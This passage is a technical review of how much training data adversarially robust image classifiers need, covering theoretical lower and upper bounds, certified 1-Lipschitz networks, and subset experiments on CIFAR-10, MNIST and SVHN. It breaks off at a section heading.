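A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_j$ and adds the results. The strongest L-infinity attack shifts every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$.

Suppose $d=3{,}072$, $\sigma=4.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. With one training example, each weight is the true entry of $\mu$ plus noise with standard deviation 4.8, and the average weight has a magnitude of about 3.9. The signal contributes about 1 per value to the score, and the attack removes $0.25\times3.9\approx0.98$, nearly all of it. The noisy weights do little harm on unaltered images, because their errors are unrelated to the noise in the new image and mostly cancel, but the attacker can exploit every weight. Averaging five examples reduces the average magnitude to about 1.9, so the attack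 removes only 0.47 per value.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy, averaging | Adversarial accuracy, averaging | Adversarial accuracy, best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 52% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

These figures are large-$d$ approximations for a randomly drawn $\mu$. The last column uses an optimal learner, which *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) derives for every $n$. That learner first estimates $\mu$. It then sets every entry with magnitude below $\varepsilon$ to zero, since the attacker could cancel it, and moves the others towards zero by $\varepsilon$.

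In this model, at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, clean accuracy needs one training example and adversarial accuracy needs four or five. The $\sqrt d$ in the theorems describes how this gap grows with $d$, and the gap is large only when $d$ is very large.

### The proof of the lower bound

The lower bound must hold for every possible learner, so its proof cannot depend on a model's weights. Schmidt and colleagues instead use an attack that depends only on the training set.

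1. Fix the $n$ training examples, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $y_ix_i$. Because $\mu$ came from a known Gaussian distribution, Bayes' rule gives what the sample reveals about it: $\mu$ follows a Gaussian distribution with centre $m=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z$.
2. Given only the training set, a new image of class $+1$ therefore follows a Gaussian distribution with centre $m$, and a new image of class $-1$ follows one with centre $-m$ and the same spread.
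3. The attacker subtracts $m$ from every image of class $+1$ and adds $m$ to every image of class $-1$. Both classes now have centre zero and identical distributions. If a classifier answers $+1$ on a share $p$ of such images, it is right on a share $p$ of one class and $1-p$ of the other, which averages to one half.
4. This attack stays within the budget as long as no entry of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The entries have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is around $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times as big. When $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, all of them are small enough.

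A small sample gives only a weak estimate of the difference between the classes, which the attacker can erase within the perturbation budget. More examples make $m$ larger until erasing it would exceed the budget. The same two shifts work on all images and against all classifiers, so this is also an extreme form of transferred attack, in which the attacker never needs to see the model.

The bound's constants limit what it implies about images of ordinary size. The explicit condition is $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$. With the values used above, the right-hand side is about 0.02, so the theorem does not rule out success even with one example. With the largest $\sigma$ for which one example still gives 99% clean accuracy, the right-hand side does not reach 1 until images have about 26 million values.

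Schmidt and colleagues give two more reasons the bound might not hold for real images. First, the noise in real images may be much smaller than in the model. Second, the bound is an average over all possible $\mu$, so an algorithm with some prior knowledge of real photographs could do well on their particular $\mu$. The convolutional layers of an image network already supply part of that knowledge.

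### How the gap depends on the distribution

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) objected in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* that Schmidt and colleagues had studied one special low-noise regime, and they worked out the general Gaussian case. They measured excess error, which is how much a learned classifier's adversarial error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

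The total distance between the classes is a poor guide to difficulty under attack. Let the noise have standard deviation 1 and $d=3{,}072$, and compare two vectors $\mu$, both of length 6. One has 0.108 in every entry, and the other has a single entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere. Without an attack, the classes are equally easy to separate in both cases. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.108, the attacker can erase the evenly spread difference, so no classifier beats chance, however much data it has. With the concentrated difference, the best classifier under the same attack errs on only a few images in a billion.

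For an L2 budget and noise of standard deviation 1, their rates imply that excess error under attack is larger than excess error without one by a factor of roughly

$$\exp\left(\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Excess error falls in proportion to $1/n$, so this is also the factor by which the training set must grow to reach the same excess error. The factor is about 4 for $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and about $2\times10^{16}$ for $\|\mu\|_2=10$ and $\varepsilon=5$.

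The huge factor reflects only a small absolute difference, because in that case the excess error is about four millionths of $d/n$ under attack and even smaller without it. Prach and Lampert argue that the number of examples needed to get within, say, one percentage point of the lowest possible error matters more than how fast the error approaches that minimum. That number does seem more relevant for comparing accuracies on a reduced dataset.

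### Near-binary images: the Bernoulli model

Most pixels of an MNIST digit are almost fully black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues built a second model in which every pixel is either $-1$ or $+1$. Class $+1$ has an unknown pattern $v$ of $d$ pixels, and class $-1$ has the opposite pattern, $-v$. In each image, every pixel independently matches its class pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$ and is flipped otherwise.

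One training example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy if $\tau\ge c\,d^{-1/4}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the paper's constant $c$ gives a threshold of $\tau\approx0.23$, so the result holds when each pixel matches its class pattern at least about 73% of the time.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. Let $v$ be random, $\tau=c_1d^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon<3\tau$, and choose any number $\kappa$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. Any method that outputs a linear classifier then has an expected adversarial error of at least $\tfrac12-\kappa$ as long as the training set is so small that

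$$n\,\log(d/\kappa)\ \le\ c_2\,d\,(\varepsilon\kappa)^2.$$

The dependence on $d$ here is similar to the $\sqrt d$ of the Gaussian model, because the relevant budgets are about the size of $\tau$, and $\tau^2d$ is of order $\sqrt d$. For $\varepsilon>3\tau$, every linear classifier has an adversarial error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

The usual MNIST perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.6 on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$. In the 784-pixel example, consider a linear classifier that uses the exact $v$. The signal adds an average of $2\tau\approx0.47$ per pixel to its margin and the attack subtracts 0.6 per pixel, so it would misclassify nearly every attacked image.

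A simple non-linear step before classification solves the problem by rounding every pixel to $+1$ if it is zero or more and to $-1$ otherwise. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push any pixel across zero, so rounding restores the original image. Adversarial accuracy then equals clean accuracy, and one training example is enough for both to reach 99%.

The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker, but under attack the Gaussian model needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples. Rounding doesn't reliably remove the attacker's changes in the Gaussian model because many values lie close to any threshold, where a small shift changes the rounded result.

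MNIST is close to the Bernoulli model, so robustness to L-infinity attacks should be unusually easy to learn on it. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that rounding, whether built in or learned, explains many of the successful MNIST defences, and their experiments with networks that contain a rounding step support this. MNIST doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the edges of pen strokes contain grey pixels. An attack with the usual budget can move a pixel from 0.35 to 0.65, which makes it round the wrong way. The argument is weaker for Fashion-MNIST, whose photographs contain many more intermediate greys, and it hardly applies to CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

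### The No Free Robustness theorem

In the Gaussian model the gap grows like $\sqrt d$, and Schmidt and colleagues left open whether it could be wider. Prach and Lampert proved that it can be exponential in $d$. Their No Free Robustness theorem states that for any training-set size $n$ there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% adversarial accuracy.
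- One simple learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy on every problem in the family.
- Every learning algorithm, given $n$ examples, has an adversarial accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

Each input in the family has $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ values. The first $d-1$ are independent coin flips, $-1$ or $+1$, which together specify one corner of a hypercube. A table $\phi$ assigns a label to each of the $2^{d-1}$ corners, and each possible table defines one problem in the family. The last value of the input is the label multiplied by a number $\eta$ close to zero, $x_d=\eta\,\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})$.

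Clean classification needs no training, because the sign of $x_d$ is the label. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the first $d-1$ values to the nearest corner, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and looks up the corner's label in $\phi$. But $\phi$ is hard to learn. An attacker with a budget of only $\eta$ can set $x_d$ to zero, and the label then has to come from $\phi$. Because $\phi$ is a random table, the labels of corners in the training set give no information about the labels of other corners.

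For CIFAR-10's training-set size of $n=50{,}000$, $\log_2 n$ is about 15.6, so $d=16+7=23$. The hypercube has $2^{22}=4{,}194{,}304$ corners, and the training set covers at most 50,000 of them, or 1.2%. Suppose the learner is right on all of those and guesses on the others. Its average adversarial error is then at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{50{,}000}{2^{22}}\right)=\frac12-\frac{50{,}000}{2^{23}}\approx 49.4\%.$$

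The learner would need about 16 million examples to get the error down to 1% by memorising corners, and each additional coin-flip value doubles that number.

Real data does not resemble $\phi$. Two inputs that differ in a single coin flip have unrelated labels, whereas a photograph of a dog with one changed pixel is still a photograph of a dog. A theorem in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) helps explain the source of the difficulty. If a finite collection of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to learn robustly is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a million candidates, the natural logarithm is only about 14. For the hypercube family with $d=23$, which has $2^{2^{22}}$ possible tables, it is in the millions.

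Robust learning can also be hard when labels are not random. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) studies a family of simple rules, each of which gives an input of $k$ bits the label 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. If the attacker can flip a number of bits that grows faster than $\log k$, no number of examples polynomial in $k$ is enough for robust learning. The paper compares the prediction with the correct label of the altered input, whereas image studies use the original input's label, so the result does not transfer directly to the accuracies they report.

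### An upper bound from nearest neighbours

Prach and Lampert also proved that an exponential number of examples is always enough under fairly mild conditions. Suppose that all inputs lie in $[0,1]^d$ and that some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to L-infinity perturbations of size $r$. Then, with

$$n\ \ge\ 37\left\lceil\frac1r\right\rceil^d$$

training examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has an average adversarial accuracy of at least 99% at the smaller budget $r/2$.

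The proof starts from distances. Two inputs with different labels must be at least $2r$ apart, or the robust classifier could not be right around both. Suppose a test input has a training example within distance $r$, which must share its label. After a perturbation of at most $r/2$, that example is still within $\tfrac32r$, while every example of another class is at least $\tfrac32r$ away. So the nearest neighbour keeps the correct label. (A perfect tie has to be excluded, which the proof does by using a strict inequality.)

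Dividing the cube into $\lceil1/r\rceil^d$ boxes with sides of at most $r$ gives a bound on how often a test input lacks such a neighbour. Two inputs in the same box are within $r$ of each other, and the probability that a test input lands in a box without training examples is at most $\lceil1/r\rceil^d/(en)$, which is just under 1% when $n=37\lceil1/r\rceil^d$.

The bound is too large to be useful for images. Robustness at CIFAR-10's usual perturbation limit of 8/255 requires $r=16/255$, so $\lceil1/r\rceil=16$ and the bound is $37\times16^{3072}$, or about $10^{3700}$ images. But real photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28, meaning that the distance to the nearest of $n$ training images shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/28}$. Halving that distance would take $2^{28}$, or about 270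 million, times as many images. They calculate that bringing the nearest neighbour to an L2 distance of about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ images.

This rules out nearest neighbours as a practical method on CIFAR-10, but not other methods, because a neural network can use regularities that raw pixel distance misses. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 44% accuracy under AutoAttack with only 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-10 is clearly much easier than the theorem's hypercube.

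### Worst-case theory finds no gap

Two results seem to contradict all this. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning.

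Their theorems concern a fixed class of classifiers with VC dimension $D$, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, then

$$n=O\left(\frac{D+\log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}\right)$$

examples are enough to reach an adversarial error of at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$. This holds for any set of permitted perturbations, and ordinary learning without an attacker has the same bound. The best earlier bound for robust learning could be exponential in $D$.

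The results are consistent with the gaps described above because the worst-case bound covers the hardest distribution for the class, where clean accuracy also requires many examples. In the hypercube example, the class of all tables on 22 coin flips has $D=2^{22}$, so the bound allows for millions of examples. Without the tiny last value, clean classification would need millions as well. The gap in the No Free Robustness theorem exists because that value lets a classifier reach clean accuracy with very few examples. The Gaussian model is also a specific distribution on which clean accuracy requires few examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri themselves contrast their result with the distribution-specific gap of Schmidt and colleagues.

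CIFAR-10 is a fixed dataset from one particular distribution, so the worst-case theorems do not predict that clean and adversarial accuracy will follow the same curve as the number of training examples grows.

Adversarial training approximates robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on attacked training examples. An earlier theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro shows that this method can fail even for a class with $D=1$, as can every other method that must output a member of the class. The new proofs avoid this problem by voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri fit a robust classifier to every possible subset of the training examples, which is equivalent to keeping each example with probability one half, and use the majority vote to decide each label. An attacker can often fool any one of these classifiers, but changing the majority vote requires a single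 perturbation that fools about half of them at once.

Voting over every subset is impossible in practice, but voting over a random selection of subsets can replace it. Montasser proved that the number of voters needed can still be exponential in $D$ for some classes. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider it an open question whether voting among adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap on image data.

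Requiring correctness under *every* permitted perturbation can also increase the number of training examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs classes for which robustness to all but a small share of perturbations needs only as many examples as ordinary learning, while robustness to all of them needs more. Adversarial accuracy, as image studies define it, requires robustness to all permitted perturbations.

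### Which assumptions hold for real images

These theorems are about invented distributions or worst cases, so none gives the size of the gap on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Researchers can still check whether the real datasets meet the conditions that produce a gap.

Explaining low adversarial accuracy by scarce data assumes that a robust and accurate classifier exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.737 on MNIST. An attacker who can move each of two images by $\varepsilon$ can make them meet only if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which is about 0.063 for CIFAR-10's usual budget and 0.6 for MNIST's. The smallest distance exceeds this limit on both datasets, but by a much smaller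 proportion on MNIST.

Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are separated in this way throughout the distribution, a perfectly robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. They measured only the available images, and a larger collection might contain closer pairs from different classes, but such pairs would have to be rare. The classifier in the proof also requires every possible image of each class, so we can infer little from the proof about how many examples a learner would need.

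The other condition, which the hypercube example relies on, is that the data contain features useful for clean classification but too small to survive an attack. Prach and Lampert looked for such features in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are 3,072 perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the images' variance, but a standard network still reached 85% clean accuracy on what remained. A network trained on only the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance, classified 39% of test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

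By contrast, a standard network generalised poorly when trained on the 16 directions with the most variation, which hold 72% of the variance. It correctly classified at least 99% of the training images but only 43% of the test images.

To imitate the hypercube more closely, Prach and Lampert then kept only the top 16 directions and those after the 512th. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 86%. Certified robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255, measured with a different type of network built for such guarantees, fell from 62% to 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains small features that help only when there is no attacker. But its larger features, unlike the hypercube's labels, follow patterns that a network can partly learn from 50,000 images. No theorem gives the number of images needed to learn the rest.

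## Measured adversarial accuracy as the training set shrinks

Training on subsets of increasing size directly shows how much data robustness needs. Schmidt and colleagues did this in 2018 with adversarial training and PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Prach and Lampert did it in 2024 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), using networks designed to make robustness easy to prove. In both studies, adversarial accuracy rose with the number of training images, and neither found a plateau within CIFAR-10's 50,000.

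### The gap on the full CIFAR-10 training set

Schmidt and colleagues first trained a wide residual network adversarially on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, until it classified nearly all of the attacked training images correctly. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, a generalization gap of about 50 points. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it classified roughly 40% of the test images correctly only when they were not attacked. On the full MNIST training set, adversarial training gave around 90% adversarial accuracy with only a small generalization gap.

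The CIFAR-10 network was clearly large enough to fit the training images robustly, and the training procedure worked. What failed was the step from training images to new ones, and more training images are the usual remedy for that. The gap alone doesn't prove that they would help, though, which is why the subsets are needed. (At the time, 47% was the best published adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below today's 74%.)

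The gap depends on the perturbation budget and on when training stops. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Adversarial accuracy on the test images peaked partway through training and then fell, while accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern known as robust overfitting. It was worst at the larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255. A curve of adversarial accuracy against training set size may therefore look different if it uses the final network from each run instead of the best checkpoint.

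### Attacks on networks trained with fewer images

For the subsets, Schmidt and colleagues used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with a wider version for the harder SVHN attacks. PGD took 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets during training, and 20 on all three during testing. They set the step size so that the steps together could cover 2.5 times the budget, enough to cross the permitted range from edge to edge.

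Each plotted point is the best result from any network at that training-set size and test budget. Standard training usually gave the best clean accuracy, while the largest training budget gave the best adversarial accuracy at almost every test budget. A point on the clean curve and the point directly below it on the adversarial curve therefore usually come from different networks, and the distance between them is not the drop in accuracy for any single network.

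The paper's main conclusion is that networks need significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on clean data. Part of this follows from the definitions. A network's adversarial accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, so the best adversarial accuracy at each training set size can't exceed the best clean accuracy. The adversarial curve therefore can't reach any given level with fewer images than the clean curve. The informative results are how many more images it needs and where each curve levels off, since the definitions don't determine either.

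The evidence is clearest on SVHN, where clean accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer training images than adversarial accuracy did. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since clean accuracy has little room to rise once it is near 100%. Even so, over a range of training set sizes, adding images still improved adversarial accuracy after clean accuracy had stopped rising.

A dataset shows this pattern only if it is large enough for both curves to flatten. SVHN's training set is about 12 times as large as CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-10, no method known in 2018 exceeded 50% adversarial accuracy even at a mild perturbation budget, and the curve ends at 50,000 images. That curve alone doesn't show whether adversarial accuracy would level off near 50% or keep climbing with more data.

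### A layer that saves data on MNIST

Plotting the best result at each size is meant to separate the dataset from the model, but another experiment by Schmidt and colleagues shows how hard that is. They replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, which turn each pixel value $x$ into

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(x-(1-\varepsilon)),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

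At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.1, and both filters still give 0, so the change has no effect. A white pixel under attack lies between 0.9 and 1, and the first filter maps it to between 0.8 and 0.9, still far from 0. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so the attacker can't usefully change most of the pixels.

With these filters, networks reached good adversarial accuracy from significantly fewer images. Even without adversarial training, the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the fixed layer only removed the need to learn them from data. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to black or white.

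The number of images needed for robustness on MNIST therefore depends a good deal on the network's design. The best result from a handful of settings shows only how well those settings work on a dataset, and a better design might need fewer images.

### How a 1-Lipschitz network gives a certificate

Prach and Lampert did not attack their networks. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Let $g(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, with the highest score deciding the prediction. The network is 1-Lipschitz if, for all images $x$ and $x'$,

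$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le\|x-x'\|_2.$$

Suppose an attacker makes a perturbation of L2 length at most $\varepsilon$. The list of scores then also moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker does most damage by splitting this movement between two scores, lowering the correct class by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ and raising a rival by the same amount. That reduces the lead of the correct class by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. If the lead was larger than this to begin with, no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy counts the test images for which this holds:

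$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\Big[g_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_{c\ne y_i}g_c(x_i)>\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\Big].$$

The calculation requires running the network once per image. Prach and Lampert used the usual budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, at which the correct class needs a lead of 0.20. This is less than a third of the L2 budget of 0.5 that many attack studies use. It allows a change of 36 levels in a single pixel value, or about two thirds of a level in every value of a CIFAR-10 image.

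A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so designers constrain each layer separately. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ is 1-Lipschitz if $W$ never lengthens a vector, meaning its largest singular value is at most 1. Prach and Lampert used two layer types, AOL and CPL, that rescale the weights to guarantee this.

Most ordinary image networks also have some limit $L$ on how much they can amplify a change, and the lead they need is then $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. But the limits that can be found with little computation are usually too large to give useful certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. The lead in an ordinary 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certificate for every change up to 0.24. A large lead in an ordinary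 network therefore does not guarantee robustness.

### Five points per doubling

On subsets of CIFAR-10, with total computation held constant, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. A convolutional network of this kind reached 62% with all 50,000 images. Going down from there, the rule implies about 57% with 25,000 images, 50% with 10,000 and 45% with 5,000. (These are calculations from the rule, and the measured points scatter around it.)

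Accuracy cannot rise in a straight line forever, though if it did, it would reach 90% at about 2.4 million images. Across three datasets, Prach and Lampert describe an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the logarithm of training-set size. CIFAR-100 is at the bottom of the curve, where there are few images per class and accuracy stays near chance. CIFAR-10 is in the steep middle, and MNIST is at the top, where gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

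An S-shaped curve is a plausible description, but it is pieced together from datasets that differ in difficulty and number of classes, and it doesn't predict where the CIFAR-10 curve will start to bend. It does suggest that comparing slopes between datasets can be misleading. Doubling the training set may add very little accuracy both on MNIST, which is near the top of the S, and on a tiny subset of CIFAR-100, which is near the bottom.

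Prach and Lampert don't know why the middle of the curve is straight, but they offer two explanations. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on its $k$ nearest training images. The $i$-th image added to a training set has a chance of about $k/i$ of being among them. When the set grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$ images, the expected number of such useful additions is about

$$\sum_{i=n_1+1}^{n_2}\frac ki\approx k\ln\frac{n_2}{n_1}.$$

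Growing the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 images adds as many useful images as growing it from 25,000 to 50,000. If each useful image helps about equally, every doubling raises adversarial accuracy by about the same amount.

The other explanation is based on the distance to the nearest training image. They estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 28 for CIFAR-10, which means that each doubling of the training set brings the nearest image about 2.5% closer. Over the available sizes, the distance falls almost in a straight line against $\log n$, which they confirmed on the real images. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks do better on test images that have a close neighbour in the training set, at least when closeness is measured by the angle between images. Neither argument is a proof, and a network is not a nearest-neighbour rule, but both suggest that the straight line isn't specific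 to one architecture.

### Longer training, larger networks and other designs

Prach and Lampert tested several possible reasons, other than the shortage of images, why small training sets do badly.

Training three models for more and more epochs on a fixed dataset raised accuracy, but much less than adding data did, and the gains shrank as training continued. Extra computation is expected to help more when the dataset is also larger.

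The networks were also able to fit the training data. With random alterations of the training images (crops, flips and blanked-out patches), the convolutional network's certified accuracy was 93% on the training set and 62% on the test set. A fully connected network trained without those alterations, for 3,000 epochs and with larger leads required, had certificates for almost every training image even at a budget of 1, about seven times the usual one, but still did far worse on the test images. The full-data gap that Schmidt and colleagues found with attacks therefore also appears with certificates, which don't depend on the strength of an attack.

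Networks restricted to be 1-Lipschitz can still reach good clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained the same architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, by changing only a parameter in the loss function.

Their most surprising result was that convolutional and fully connected networks had very similar certified accuracy on every dataset after long enough robust training. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. This assumption helps a great deal in standard training. The MNIST filters of Schmidt and colleagues also helped a great deal, so built-in assumptions can reduce the amount of data needed, but convolution doesn't seem to be the right one for this task.

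Prach and Lampert conclude from these results that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance, but later results suggest that this is too strong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, whose certified accuracy at 36/255 ranges from 61.4% to 73.2%. If doubling the data adds five points, matching that difference with data alone would take about five times as many images. Network size explains some of the difference. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging an older 1-Lipschitz design from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters added six points of certified accuracy, although it also concludes that robustness needs much more data as well as larger networks.

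Larger networks eventually run into the shortage of images too. Hu and colleagues trained a network with 64 million parameters and one with 256 million on the same CIFAR-10 images:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The larger network was more accurate on clean images and at the smallest budget, but less accurate at the largest. Enlarging it further continued to raise clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to robust overfitting on a small dataset. The best network size for a reduced dataset may therefore depend on the budget, and choosing it by clean accuracy could lead to the wrong size.

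### Features too small to certify

Prach and Lampert also investigated why robust networks need more data. In their principal-component experiment, standard networks did well on directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary very little. The table adds the certified results for the same directions, numbered from most to least variation.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, standard network | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
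|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

On directions 513 to 3,072, the 1-Lipschitz network did no better than one that gives every image the same label, even on its own training images. The network cannot magnify differences between images, so if two images from different classes lie closer together than twice the perturbation budget, it can't certify both. Most images are very close together here because these directions contain so little variation.

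With only the 16 largest directions, by contrast, the network could fit the training images robustly (97% of them when training used no random alterations), but its certified accuracy on the test images was only 31%. Adding directions 17 to 512 raised this to 61%. Most of the information that helps a robust network classify new images therefore lies in these middle directions. A standard network still reached 86% clean accuracy without them.

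This fits the idea that robust training has fewer useful features to work with and so needs more examples to learn them. The experiment doesn't measure how many more, because every network in the table was trained on all 50,000 images. It also covers only features that are directions in pixel space, and a network can use far more complicated ones.

### What the two kinds of curve can establish

The results of Schmidt and colleagues are upper bounds on true adversarial accuracy, and those of Prach and Lampert are lower bounds. The two can't be combined into a range for a single true accuracy, because the networks, norms and perturbation budgets all differ.

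Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, and the bound can be loose. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast training method on CIFAR-10 with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Schmidt and colleagues tested only with PGD, two years before AutoAttack existed. If PGD's error varies with training-set size, their curve misstates how adversarial accuracy changes with training-set size, as well as the accuracy at each size.

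Lower bounds have a similar weakness, because a network may resist every perturbation of an image and still lack the 0.20 lead required for certification. Some of the five-point gain per doubling could therefore come from larger leads on images that were already safe. An L2 attack on the same networks would take little compute and would show how much of it does.

Certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference program for one certification method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that budget than the certificate allowed. A common method for computing the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates the value and makes the certificate overstate robustness.

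The two designs also measure different things. Schmidt and colleagues took the best of several settings at each size, which estimates what is achievable with that many images. Prach and Lampert kept one method and retuned only its learning rate, which shows what that method gains from more images. The two designs can give opposite results. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) compares two ways of fitting a curve to simulated data. When the sample grew from 80 to 300 points, the error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that smooths over noise, and rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for one that passes through every point. Plotting the best result at each size would show error falling with more data, while testing only the second method would show it rising.

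That example is regression on artificial data, but networks that fit all their attacked training images also come close to passing through every point. This similarity is a reason to be careful with a curve from a single method, particularly if that method trains networks to a perfect fit.

### Newer experiments on reduced datasets

More recent subset experiments have mostly fixed the training-set size and varied something else. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reduces MNIST to 1,000 training images and measures the generalization gap of adversarial training at different budgets, with ten runs for each. The gap often grew quickly at small budgets and more slowly at larger ones. Deeper or wider networks did not have drastically larger gaps. Images with 196 pixel values gave a larger gap than images with 3,136, so the number of pixels is a poor guide to how much data a task needs, whereas in the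 Gaussian model the need for data grows with the number of values.

Which images a subset contains can matter as much as how many it contains. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adversarially trained networks on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images plus 5,000 especially hard ones. Dropping the hard images halfway through training halved the training set but made the networks more robust. The rule of five points per doubling is for random subsets and doesn't apply when images are selected by difficulty.

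Comparisons between published models show a much weaker effect of data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points in the share of correctly classified images that an attack could spoil, whereas five points per doubling would amount to about 17 points. But the attacks were changes such as coloured masks, pasted objects and different styles, with no perturbation budget and no search for the worst case. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and the models differed in architecture, training method and image quality. A subsampling experiment removes most of these differences by design, but it can't test training sets larger than the original dataset.

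## How the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training changes with training-set size

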